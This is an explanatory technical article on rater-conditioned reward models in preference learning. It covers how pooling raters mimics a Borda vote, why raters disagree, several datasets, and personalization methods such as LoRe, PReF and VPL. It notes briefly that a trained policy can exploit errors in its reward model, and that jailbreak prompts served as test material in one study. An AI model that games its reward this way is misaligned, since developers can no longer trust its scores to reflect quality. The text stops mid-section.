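# Reward models conditioned on rater identity in preference learning

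## What does a reward model lose when its raters are pooled?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, fitted so that the responses people prefer get higher numbers. To tune a chatbot, developers show people pairs of responses, fit a reward model to their choices, and then train a language model to write responses that score well. A *rater* is anyone whose choices or scores are used to fit the reward model, including paid annotators, crowd workers and ordinary users.

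Raters often disagree. Developers usually ignore who made each choice and fit a single *pooled* reward model to all the choices, as if one person had made them. A *rater-conditioned* reward model instead gives a score that depends on the rater as well as the prompt and the response. The model may represent the rater by a recorded identity, by a type inferred from a few choices, or by membership in one of several groups, each with its own reward. Whether conditioning on the rater is an improvement depends on what pooling loses and why raters disagree.

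### Comparisons, reward, policy

The standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) justifies further training on the grounds that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The first step is therefore to collect comparisons, in which a rater sees a prompt $x$ and two responses and picks one.

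The second step turns the choices into a reward $r(x,y)$ for each response $y$. In practice developers often take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and put in its place a small component that returns a single number. To fit that number they need an assumption about how rewards produce choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

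The chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards. A gap of 0 means a coin flip, a gap of 1 means about 73 percent, a gap of 2 about 88 percent, and a gap of 4 about 98 percent. Fitting means choosing the reward that makes the observed choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the loss

$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

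where $y_w$ is the response the rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater turned down. Adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing in this formula. As Liu and colleagues note, only differences in reward are therefore *identifiable*, meaning that the data fix them.

In the third step the developers train the language model, now called the *policy*, to produce responses with high reward. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

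$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and $\tau$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy may learn to exploit errors in the reward model. Even with it, training still pushes the policy toward higher reward, so errors from the second step show up in what the chatbot writes.

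### Dropping the index

A complete row of preference data records the rater $k$, the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. The loss above does not include $k$. For a single pair of responses, A and B, with $n_A$ votes for A and $n_B$ for B, the reward gap that best fits the votes is $\log(n_A/n_B)$, which depends only on the two counts.

Suppose that 60 percent of raters prefer A with a utility gap of +2, and 40 percent prefer B with a gap of −4. Raters in the majority pick A 88 percent of the time; raters in the minority pick it about 2 percent of the time. Over everyone, the choice rate for A is

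$$0.6 \times 0.881 + 0.4 \times 0.018 \approx 0.54$$

and the pooled reward puts A ahead by about 0.14. Average utility points the other way. It comes to $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 4 = -0.4$, in favour of B. A policy that follows the pooled reward leans toward the response that does less good on average, because a strong preference and a mild one both end up as one vote.

The same pooled reward would also fit a population in which every rater slightly preferred A, by 0.14. So pooling hides whether raters disagree, as well as how strongly. The index $k$ would help because it links each rater's votes. A rater who picks B in 98 out of 100 pairs of this kind can be told apart from one who wavers only if the votes are grouped by rater.

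The average of −0.4 doesn't establish that B is the right answer, because it assumes that a unit of utility is worth the same in both groups and that consistent choosing reflects strong feeling. If the majority were clicking in haste, their true gap might be +4, as large as the minority's, and the average would then be +0.8, in favour of A. The example shows that pooling can favour a different answer from average utility, but it doesn't establish whose utility should count for more.

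Real reward models can represent disagreement worse than averaging alone would predict. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Bradley–Terry reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two datasets in which several raters had judged each pair. One version used the majority's choice as the label, which is common practice. Another used every rater's label as a separate training example. On held-out pairs that had divided the raters, the models predicted reward gaps similar to those for pairs on which raters agreed, even when trained on every label. Averaging alone doesn't explain this, because a pooled model should predict a reward gap near zero for an evenly split pair.

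### Pooling as a vote

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a pooled reward model computes in general. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but never reaches the reward model. The rater's identity is the plainest case. A momentary slip of judgment counts too, so the theory covers noisy choices like those in the example. Their theorem holds for unlimited data in which every pair of responses is equally likely to come up: the pooled Bradley–Terry reward then ranks responses in exactly the order of their Borda count,

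$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of responses and $p(a,b)$ is the share of votes for $a$ when it meets $b$. The Borda count is an old voting rule. In its familiar form each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival placed below it; the formula is a rescaling of that score.

The match follows from the loss. When the loss is at its minimum, a response's predicted wins, summed over all its rivals, equal its actual wins. The predicted total rises with the reward, so a response with more wins gets a higher reward. The theorem also includes a small penalty on large rewards, which does not change this order.

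With two responses, the Borda count is just a majority vote. With three, it can favor a response that loses to another by majority vote. Say 60 percent of raters rank A over B over C, 40 percent rank B over C over A, and all of them vote according to their rankings. A beats each rival with 60 percent of the vote. But B wins 40 percent of the votes against A and all of them against C, so its average is 70 percent and it ranks first. With C's reward set to zero, the fitted rewards are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, lists this among the failures that RLHF inherits from Borda, which can pass over a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one head to head. The result may be acceptable, since every rater in the example ranks B first or second. But no developer deliberately chose this rule, and removing C from the data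 would put A back in the lead.

Borda rankings can also differ from rankings by average utility, and Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example. A company tunes a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off. The chatbot could mention the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most raters find this a slight nuisance and vote against it, so the pooled reward trains the chatbot to leave it out, even though a few raters depend on it.

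The pooled reward ranks responses just as average utility would if raters' departures from the average have the same well-behaved random distribution for every response and are independent across responses. The ranking can go wrong when disagreement is concentrated on particular responses, as it is with the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons with the context hidden can recover the average-utility order in every case, however much data it has.

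They also ran a test on real comparisons from HH, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. For half of it raters chose the more helpful response, and for the other half the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both halves is not told which instruction applied. The researchers gave each reward model pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm. One response in each pair was safe and the other harmful. The model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful response higher 52.4 percent of the time, the one trained on the harmlessness half did so 3.7 percent of the time, and the pooled one 25.1 percent, a rate that neither instruction produced alone. The hidden variable here was the instruction rather than the rater, but the comparisons were pooled in the same way.

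The voting analogy has limits. An election has a short list of candidates, whereas a language model can write endlessly many responses, and the set of responses changes during training, a point that *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* credits to Dai and Fleisig. Developers also don't draw their pairs of responses uniformly, so the match with the Borda count is no longer exact. Still, fitting one reward to many people settles their disagreements without taking into account what they disagreed about.

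### Why raters disagree

Some disagreement between raters comes from values or taste. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined disagreements by hand in MultiPref, a public dataset with four raters on every pair, and assigned each one or more causes. Response length played a part in 38 percent of them, formatting in 20 percent, and outright errors in a response in 14 percent. In 20 percent, the prompt was vague enough to support two sensible readings. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, and that treating it as noise is a mistake.

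Raters also differ in how reliable they are and how they use the scale. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels are not preferences at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently when asked again months later. In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated the same prompts for harm. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict of harmful or harmless reversed on 18.6 percent of the prompts. That is a large effect, but carelessness may not explain all of it, because removing raters also removes their values.

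Raters may also agree on which response is better but differ in how consistently they choose it. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) models the choice probability as $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the gap in reward and $\beta$ is a sensitivity that can vary from one judgment to the next. A low $\beta$ makes a real preference look weak. Numerical scores add another problem, since one person's 70 may be another's 85. Some disagreements are hard to classify as differences in taste or in measurement. For example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, so both can be consistent while answering different questions.

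Training on pooled votes can also teach a policy a bias toward features unrelated to quality. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) tested for this by signing responses with first names and simulating sixty raters who, on the whole, favoured women's names. It trained policies by direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy directly to the raters' choices, without a separate reward model, under the same Bradley–Terry assumption. The starting model signed with a woman's name half the time. After training on the biased votes, a small policy did so with probability 0.96, a much stronger bias than the votes contained.

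These sources are easy to tell apart in theory but can look identical in the votes. Length is the best example, because researchers have interpreted the same dataset both ways. When one response in MultiPref had at least one and a half times as many words as the other, raters chose the longer one 73 percent of the time. Ferrara and colleagues treat that preference as a bias and aim to remove it, though they grant that a longer answer is sometimes better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues treat verbosity as a matter of taste, and the votes are consistent with both interpretations.

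### Two purposes

People who build rater-conditioned reward models want one of two things from them, and the papers don't always say which. Suppose the reward for rater $k$ splits into two parts:

$$r_k(x,y) = s(x,y) + d_k(x,y)$$

Rater $k$'s reward is the sum of a *shared component* $s$, which is the same for every rater, and a *rater-specific deviation* $d_k$.

Conditioning a reward model on rater identity can serve two purposes. One is to serve each person, using the rater's deviation from the shared component to, for example, give short answers to someone who likes them short. The other is to separate what a fallible rater would say from what is right. In this case, the deviation is estimated and discarded, in the hope that the shared component is closer to the judgment of a *careful rater*, someone who judges attentively, with time and relevant knowledge, and would stand by the judgment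 on review. For example, if a rater rewards a confident answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine, the chatbot should not learn to give that rater more wrong doses.

In the example with A and B, the purposes lead to different policies from the same votes. If the 40 percent have different tastes, serving each person means giving B to them and A to everyone else. If they marked A down because it was short, and brevity has no bearing on its quality, then A may be the right response for everyone. The mathematics of the split is the same in both cases. It also doesn't guarantee that $s$ is free of error. Errors that differ from rater to rater go into the deviations, but an error that all raters share would go into $s$ along with everything worth keeping.

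### Data that record who chose

Either purpose requires a record of which rater made each choice, and many datasets lack one. HH, for example, has about 169,000 comparisons from 115 raters but does not identify who made each comparison. Four public datasets do link choices to raters, in different ways.

| Dataset | Raters | What they judged | Labels per rater | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
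| PRISM | 1,500 | Responses in their own conversations, scored 1–100 | Median 19 comparisons | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Best of four responses | Median 67 comparisons | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| MultiPref | 227 | Pairs of responses, ties allowed | Mean about 184 | 4 |
| PluriHarms | 100 | Prompts, scored 0–100 for harm | 150 | 100 |

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) recruited English speakers born in 75 countries through Prolific. It included samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States, but the participants as a whole still skew white, Western and educated. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and values, then held up to about six conversations with chatbots on free topics, personal values or controversial issues. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening prompt, and the participant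 scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without seeing the number. In later turns, the participant scored two answers from the model that had scored highest on the opening prompt. The 8,011 conversations contain 68,371 scored responses. Kirk and colleagues warn that slider scores are less comparable between people than choices are. Disagreement is also hard to study with this data because participants wrote their own prompts, so two raters hardly ever judged the same thing, and a difference between their scores may reflect a difference between their conversations.

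Zhang, Milli and colleagues built the Community Alignment dataset partly to fix this (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). They hired raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India and collected 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English. Raters wrote many of the prompts but also judged responses to a shared set, so their comparisons overlap. For 44 percent of the comparisons, they explained their choice in their own words.

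The same researchers also found that language models' responses vary too little in the values they express, a problem that keeping better records of raters would not solve. They surveyed 15,000 people in the five countries and compared the values people favoured in responses with those that 21 language models expressed when answering the same prompts. In English, the models' answers matched only 41 percent of people's preferences, because nearly all of them leaned secular and toward self-expression. If all the responses on offer lean the same way, the votes will show no difference between a religious rater and a secular one. For Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues therefore asked a model to write several responses at once that represented diverse values. When they tested this approach on PRISM's prompts, using an AI judge in place of raters with known values, fine-tuned models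 beat the originals at expressing the target value in about 70 to 90 percent of cases. With ordinary sampling, the figure was close to chance.

MultiPref has fewer raters, each of whom made far more judgments. Ferrara and colleagues count 10,461 comparisons over 5,323 prompts, with two crowd workers and two experts judging each comparison. Raters called 26 percent of the judgments ties. Agreement was low. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.268, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On about 39 percent of the pairs, the raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. On 11 percent, each response had a rater who found it significantly better than the other. Because it includes both experts and crowd workers, MultiPref comes closest of the four to testing whether more careful judgment differs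 from ordinary judgment, although experts can also be hasty or fond of long answers.

Unlike the other datasets, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) has ratings of prompts rather than responses, so an ordinary reward model could not be trained on it directly. Its strength is that all 100 raters, who were in the United States, scored all 150 prompts, so any two raters can be compared on the same material. Most of the prompts were chosen to be borderline. Li and colleagues also recorded the raters' demographics, moral values, empathy and experience of online abuse. These traits explained only 2.3 percent of the variance in ratings on their own, and 6.9 percent with interactions among them, against 27 percent for features of the prompts. Li and colleagues point out that rater traits could explain only a limited share, because most of the variation was between prompts. Even so, a rater's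 education, politics and values did little to predict how that rater would score a prompt.

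## How can a reward model use the identity of a known rater?

If a dataset records who made each choice, a developer can estimate a reward for every rater in it. Designs differ mainly in how much the raters share. At one extreme, each rater has a separate model, fitted only to that person's choices. At the other, all raters share one model, which represents each rater by a few numbers or by some text placed before the prompt. With more sharing, a few choices can be enough to fit a new rater, but the range of tastes the model can represent may be narrower.

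### A separate reward for each rater

The simplest approach is to fit a separate reward to each rater's choices. A developer can do this without retraining a whole language model, by keeping a pretrained model fixed and using it to turn each prompt and response into an *embedding* $e(x,y)$, a long list of numbers that summarises the text. The reward is then a weighted sum of those numbers. Liu and colleagues point out that fitting the weights under the Bradley–Terry model amounts to logistic regression on the difference between two embeddings.

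A separate model for each rater has too many weights to determine from the few choices most raters make. A typical model with 7 billion parameters produces embeddings of 4,096 numbers, each of which needs a weight, while the median PRISM participant supplied 19 comparisons. Infinitely many sets of weights will match almost any 19 choices perfectly, even choices made by flipping a coin, and these sets disagree about the next pair. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) found that separate models needed about 25 times as much data from each rater to perform as well as the paper's shared design. A separate model also can't be fitted for a person who hasn't yet made any choices.

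### One model with a vector for each rater

An early way of sharing was P-RLHF, which Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. One language model serves everyone, and it receives a learned vector for the rater along with the prompt. For rater $i$ the vector is

$$z_i = z_0 + o_i$$

where $z_0$ is a generic vector common to all raters and $o_i$ is the rater's own offset. Language models turn each word of a prompt into a list of numbers before processing it, and training can adjust extra lists that correspond to no real word. In P-RLHF a rater's vector is a block of such invented words, ten of them in the main experiments, placed before the prompt.

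Li, Zhou and colleagues train the policy directly with DPO, so the reward is implicit: a response has a high reward if training has made it much more probable than it was under the starting model. Their loss uses each choice twice:

$$L = -\alpha \log \sigma(\Delta_i) - (1-\alpha)\log \sigma(\Delta_0)$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the implied reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses when the model receives the rater's own vector, and $\Delta_0$ is the gap when it receives the generic vector $z_0$. The first term fits the model to each rater's choices. The second trains $z_0$ on everyone's choices, so the model has a vector to use for unknown raters.

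The generic vector $z_0$ reproduces the majority's taste along with anything the raters share, because the second term of the loss is the ordinary pooled loss. Li, Zhou and colleagues describe the vector as capturing what raters have in common, such as a concern for factuality and safety, but their first experiment suggests that it also captures majority taste. They took ten people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts and replaced their real choices with simulated ones, in which seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. Although these raters shared no preference about length, the model wrote long summaries when given the generic vector, much as a model trained by ordinary DPO did.

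For the three raters who preferred short summaries, the model returned empty responses. Li, Zhou and colleagues count this as a success because an empty response is the shortest possible and the training data contained none. But a real person who likes brevity is unlikely to want a blank reply. The simulated choices showed only that shorter was better within the range of lengths offered.

The other tests of P-RLHF used language models as judges. With six simulated raters who had opposing preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, GPT-4 preferred P-RLHF's responses to those of ordinary DPO 91 percent of the time on average. On PRISM, GPT-4o played the part of 20 participants, who did not judge the new responses themselves, and favoured P-RLHF in 62 to 66 percent of 76 test cases, depending on the version. Ties counted as wins for both sides, so evenly matched methods would each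 score above 50 percent.

Ten vectors of 4,096 numbers come to about 41,000 numbers per rater, ten times as many as a separate linear reward. The method instead saves parameters by having all raters share the network that processes these vectors. A smaller version of P-RLHF builds every rater's vector out of $K$ common vectors, so each rater needs only $K$ mixing weights. With $K$ set to 10 or 100, it did about as well as the full version on PRISM.

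### A few directions that raters weight differently

Two methods from 2025 simplify the reward itself in the same way, using an idea from recommender systems. They are low-rank reward modeling, or *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), and reward factorization, or PReF (Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025). The rewards can be pictured as a table with a row for each rater and a column for each response. If tastes vary in only a few ways, a few numbers per rater and a few per response are enough to reproduce the table. Because there are too many possible responses to list, the model computes each response's numbers from its text.

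In the notation of Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, the low-rank reward is

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top} V w_u$$

The embedding $e(x,y)$ has 4,096 numbers. Each of the $K$ columns of the matrix $V$ is a direction in embedding space and gives one way of scoring any response. One column might measure detail and another warmth, although nobody labels them in advance. The $K$ weights in $w_u$ determine how much each score counts for rater $u$.

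Bose and colleagues freeze the pretrained model that produces the embeddings and train $V$ together with the weights of every rater in the training set. In LoRe, each rater's weights must be nonnegative and sum to 1. The researchers average the loss within each rater before adding it up across raters, so someone who made 500 choices has no more influence than someone who made five. With ten directions and 1,000 raters, LoRe trains about 51,000 numbers, compared with 4.1 million for 1,000 separate linear rewards.

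Unlike LoRe, which fits directions to frozen embeddings, PReF trains the network that produces the $K$ scores and allows weights of either sign. Its training procedure needs different raters to have judged the same pairs. PRISM lacks this overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues used a language model to generate the missing choices.

When a new rater arrives, $V$ stays fixed. Each of the rater's choices then reduces to $K$ numbers, $f = V^{\top}\big(e(x,y_w) - e(x,y_l)\big)$, the differences between the chosen and rejected responses along the $K$ directions. Only the weights remain to be fitted:

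$$\min_{w} \sum_j \log\big(1 + e^{-w^{\top} f_j}\big)$$

Suppose there are two directions, detail and warmth, and a new rater makes three choices. Twice, the rater picks a response that is 2 units more detailed and 1 unit colder than the alternative. Once, the rater picks a response that is 2 units warmer and 1 unit less detailed. Under LoRe's rules, the weights that best fit these choices are about 0.69 for detail and 0.31 for warmth. If one response in the next pair is 1 unit more detailed and 1 unit colder than the other, its reward is about 0.37 higher, and the model predicts that the rater will choose it 59 percent of the time.

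Without LoRe's rules, the weights in the same fit would grow without limit. Weights of 1 and 1 agree with all three choices, but weights of 10 and 10 make those choices nearly certain, which lowers the loss further. PReF prevents this by adding a penalty on the squared weights. After each answer from a new rater, it also selects the next pair to show, picking the one whose predicted outcome is most uncertain given the answers so far. In simulations, 15 answers to questions chosen this way gave better results than 40 answers to random ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises both methods for representing each rater with a single set of weights and no measure of uncertainty. PReF does compute the uncertainty, but uses it only to choose questions.

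### Opposite tastes on one direction

LoRe's ban on negative weights matters when raters have opposite preferences. Suppose that $V$ has a single column, which measures length, and that response A is one unit longer than response B. For rater $u$, A's reward then exceeds B's by $w_u$. A rater who prefers short responses needs a negative weight. Without one, the model always gives that rater at least an even chance of choosing A. The rule that weights sum to 1 is stricter. With only one column, it sets every rater's weight to 1, so the model reduces to a pooled reward.

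Signed weights solve the problem directly. With $w = 2$, the first rater chooses A 88 percent of the time, and with $w = -2$, the second does so 12 percent of the time. A second direction also solves it, within LoRe's rules. Let one column score length at 2 points per unit and the other at −2:

| Weights | Reward gap, A minus B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +2 | 88% |
| (½, ½) | 0 | 50% |
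| (0, 1) | −2 | 12% |

Eldagla and colleagues checked this on 60 simulated raters, many of whom had opposing tastes. LoRe with one direction correctly predicted 50.9 percent of held-out choices, which is about chance. A model with signed weights on one direction correctly predicted 89.0 percent, and LoRe with two directions correctly predicted 88.8 percent.

With enough directions, requiring non-negative weights doesn't limit what raters can disagree about, so it can't rule out perverse tastes. If every direction rewarded accuracy, no rater's reward could penalise it. But training chooses the directions along with the weights, and it can add a reversed direction where that fits the votes better.

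When weights can be negative, reversing a direction and changing the sign of every rater's weight on it leaves all predictions unchanged. More generally, a researcher can replace the columns of $V$ with mixtures of one another and adjust the weights to compensate. The votes therefore determine each rater's reward gaps but not the individual columns, so a weight of −2 on the third column means nothing by itself. To find directions that people could interpret, Shenfeld and colleagues took the principal components of the scores, the axes along which the scores varied most, and asked GPT-4 to label them. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which are close to traits the researchers had given their simulated raters.

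### How well the low-rank designs did

Bose and colleagues saw their clearest gains on simulated raters. They created 2,000, each of whom scored responses by a weighted mix of ten existing reward models. In the most varied population, given nine choices from each new rater, LoRe correctly predicted 93 percent of their held-out choices, compared with 86 percent for a pooled reward. These raters fit LoRe's assumptions exactly, including that the weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

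Real raters were harder to predict. Bose and colleagues used 40 people who had compared Reddit summaries, 20 for training and 20 as newcomers who gave 50 choices each. When each training rater supplied 100 choices, LoRe's accuracy on the newcomers was 66.2 percent, against 60.0 for the pooled reward. With 150 choices, the figures were 66.7 and 64.3. The gap narrowed with more data, so part of LoRe's lead at 100 choices may have come from using scarce data better rather than from modeling individual taste. On PRISM, they reported 71 percent for newcomers, against 61 for the pooled reward, but Eldagla and colleagues found a preprocessing error behind LoRe's published accuracy and got about 59 percent after correcting it.

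PReF ran a small test in which 28 volunteers each chose between two responses to each of 30 prompts. It used the first 15 choices to set the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, one response was GPT-4o's default and the other was a version adjusted to those weights. Volunteers chose the adjusted version 67 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 57 to 77 percent. The result is more impressive because the scoring directions came entirely from simulated raters. But the test doesn't show that the individual weights were responsible, because if most volunteers wanted, say, more detail than GPT-4o gives by default, a version adjusted to the average volunteer would have won too.

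### Descriptions and past choices in the input

A reward model can also receive information about the rater in its input, instead of storing learned numbers for them. *EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan et al., 2026) distinguishes two common forms of this method. In one, a language model reads some of a rater's past choices and writes a short description of the person. The system SynthesizeMe then checks the description against further choices by the same rater. In the other, the system finds past interactions similar to the new prompt and includes them as examples. P-RLHF can also take a written description alongside its learned vector.

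A reward model can use a new rater's description as soon as they supply it, and anyone can read and correct it. But people may not be able to put everything they want into words. Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with instructions that PRISM participants had written for how a chatbot should treat them. Responses that followed the instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9 percent of the time, while PReF's responses did so 76.7 percent of the time after five choices and 80.2 percent after ten. However, language models supplied choices for this version of PRISM and also judged the responses. This may have favoured PReF, because it learned from simulated choices while the instructions came from the real participants. Demographic descriptions look even less promising, because raters' traits explained so little in PluriHarms.

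Zhang, Yuan and colleagues argue that past choices can also mislead because they mix a person's lasting traits with the needs of the moment. Someone who picked the shorter answer at work may want a longer one when planning a holiday.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, studied mathematically what happens when past choices go into the input as they are. They analysed a very small transformer, the type of network behind language models, with one layer and a simplified attention mechanism. Each past comparison consists of a difference $d_j$ between the features of two responses and a label $c_j$, which is +1 or −1 depending on which one the rater chose. For a new pair with difference $d$, the network predicts

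$$\sigma\big(m^{\top} U d\big), \qquad m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j d_j$$

The average $m$ is all that the network retains about the rater. The matrix $U$, which is the same for everyone, has to turn that average into the rater's weights.

No single $U$ can do this correctly for every rater. If each past comparison differs by one unit on one feature, to which the rater gives a weight of $\theta$, then with many choices $m$ approaches $\tanh(\theta/2)$. This is 0.46 for a weight of 1 and 0.96 for a weight of 4, so four times the weight gives only about twice the average. If $U$ is right for the first rater, it gives the second a weight of 2.1, and the network predicts that the second rater will choose the better response 89 percent of the time, when the true figure is 98 percent. With two features, the network can also predict the wrong choice. If a rater weights accuracy at 4 and brevity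 at 1, $U$ gives a ratio of about 2 to 1, so the network predicts that three units of brevity will outweigh one of accuracy, when this rater actually gives more weight to the one unit of accuracy (4 against 3).

Sun and colleagues conclude that binary choices alone are not enough for this kind of adaptation, however many the network receives. They propose adding response times, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, and report better predictions on both simulated and real decisions. However, their proof doesn't establish that binary choices are insufficient in general. In the example, $\tanh(\theta/2)$ flattens out but keeps rising, so each value of $m$ corresponds to exactly one weight. Logistic regression, which PReF uses for new raters, would recover the weight from enough of the same choices. The limitation comes from the one-layer network and doesn't necessarily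 apply to a full-sized language model.

### What a stranger gets

The designs differ in how much they store about each rater, how much information a new rater must provide, and what they do before that rater has made any choices.

| Design | Numbers stored per rater | Choices from a new rater | Before any choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate linear reward | 4,096 | About 25 times as many as PReF | No reward |
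| P-RLHF | About 41,000; 10 or 100 in the cheaper version | Further training for a personal vector | Generic vector, plus any description |
| LoRe | 2 to 50 | 9 or 50 in the main tests, about 4 on PRISM | No weights unless the developer sets a default |
| PReF | About 6, beyond which gains were small | 10 to 20 | Weights of zero, so no preference |
| Written description | None | None | Reward based on the description |
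| Past choices in the input | None beyond the choices | A few | Reward based on the prompt and response alone |

The default for strangers matters because it is the closest these designs have to a shared component, and different methods can produce opposite defaults from the same votes. In the earlier example, a majority mildly preferred A and a minority strongly preferred B. Signed weights on a single direction can represent both groups, and the average weight, like average utility, favours B for a stranger. P-RLHF's generic vector, trained on the pooled votes, would favour A.

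The default can change even within one model. Eldagla and colleagues write each rater's weights as $w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$, where $\bar{w}$ is common to all raters and $\delta_u$ is the rater's own deviation, and they penalise large deviations. The penalty pulls each rater's estimate toward the common one, most strongly when the rater has made few choices, an effect called *shrinkage*. If the penalty is light and every rater has made many choices, $\bar{w}$ is close to the average of the raters' weights, and a stranger gets B. If the penalty is heavy enough to remove the deviations, $\bar{w}$ becomes the pooled weight, and the stranger gets A. Eldagla and colleagues choose the penalty by how well the model predicts held-out choices, so tuning for prediction can also affect which response a stranger sees.

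## How can a model infer a rater's type from a few labels?

LoRe and PReF solve a small fitting problem for every new rater. Developers can instead train a second network that takes any rater's choices and estimates that rater's taste in one step. The estimate may be a point in a continuous space, where every rater can be different, or a set of probabilities that the rater belongs to each of a few types. With either approach, the developer only has to know which choices came from the same person, and doesn't need the rater's name or a survey.

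### An encoder and a reward model

The best-known continuous method is variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. It trains two networks together. An *encoder* takes a few choices by one rater and outputs a probability distribution over a latent vector $z$, a list of unobserved numbers that represents the rater's taste. A reward model then scores a response from its text and a $z$ drawn from that distribution.

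A pretrained language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding. For each of the rater's past comparisons, the encoder combines the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses into one summary. An attention layer merges these summaries and produces the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of a bell curve for each entry of $z$, the vector that represents the rater's type. To score a new response, the program samples $z$ from these curves, attaches it to the response's embedding and passes both through a small network that outputs the score as a single number.

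The encoder outputs a distribution because a few choices are consistent with many tastes. Someone who once picked the shorter of two answers may like brevity, or may have disliked something else about the longer one. Poddar and colleagues also use the spread of the distribution to choose the next questions, picking those whose answers should be most informative about $z$. In simulated robot tasks, this halved the number of answers needed for the same performance.

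### The training objective

Training adjusts both networks to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{h}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_h)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z)-r(x,y_l,z)\big)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D_h$ is a set of choices by rater $h$, and $q$ is the encoder's output distribution given those choices. The *prior* $p(z)$ is the model's distribution before it has any choices, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 for each entry of $z$. With $\beta = 1$, the expression is a lower bound on the log probability of the rater's choice. Computing that probability exactly would require averaging over every possible $z$.

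The term with the logarithm, which rewards accurate predictions, is the Bradley–Terry log probability of a choice by rater $h$, averaged over draws of $z$. It trains the encoder as well as the reward model, because a more informative $z$ gives better predictions. Poddar and colleagues repeat each training choice four or eight times, each time giving the encoder a different set of the same rater's other choices.

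The $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ term is a penalty for moving a rater away from the prior. For a single entry of $z$ it equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\big)$$

which is 0 when $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$, and 0.82 when $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$. Suppose that moving a rater from the first position to the second raises the predicted probability of a choice from 50 to 80 percent. The prediction term then rises by $\ln(0.8/0.5)=0.47$. With $\beta=1$ the move costs more than it gains, and with $\beta=0.1$ it is well worth making. The penalty therefore produces shrinkage, because a rater whose choices say little stays near the centre.

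The rewards learned this way can have very different scales for different values of $z$, which makes it hard to train one policy for everyone. In some experiments, Poddar and colleagues replaced the raw reward with the average probability that the response beats other responses, given $z$. This is a Borda count for one rater rather than the whole population. It puts every rater's rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 but compresses the strongest preferences.

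### Simulated raters with clear types

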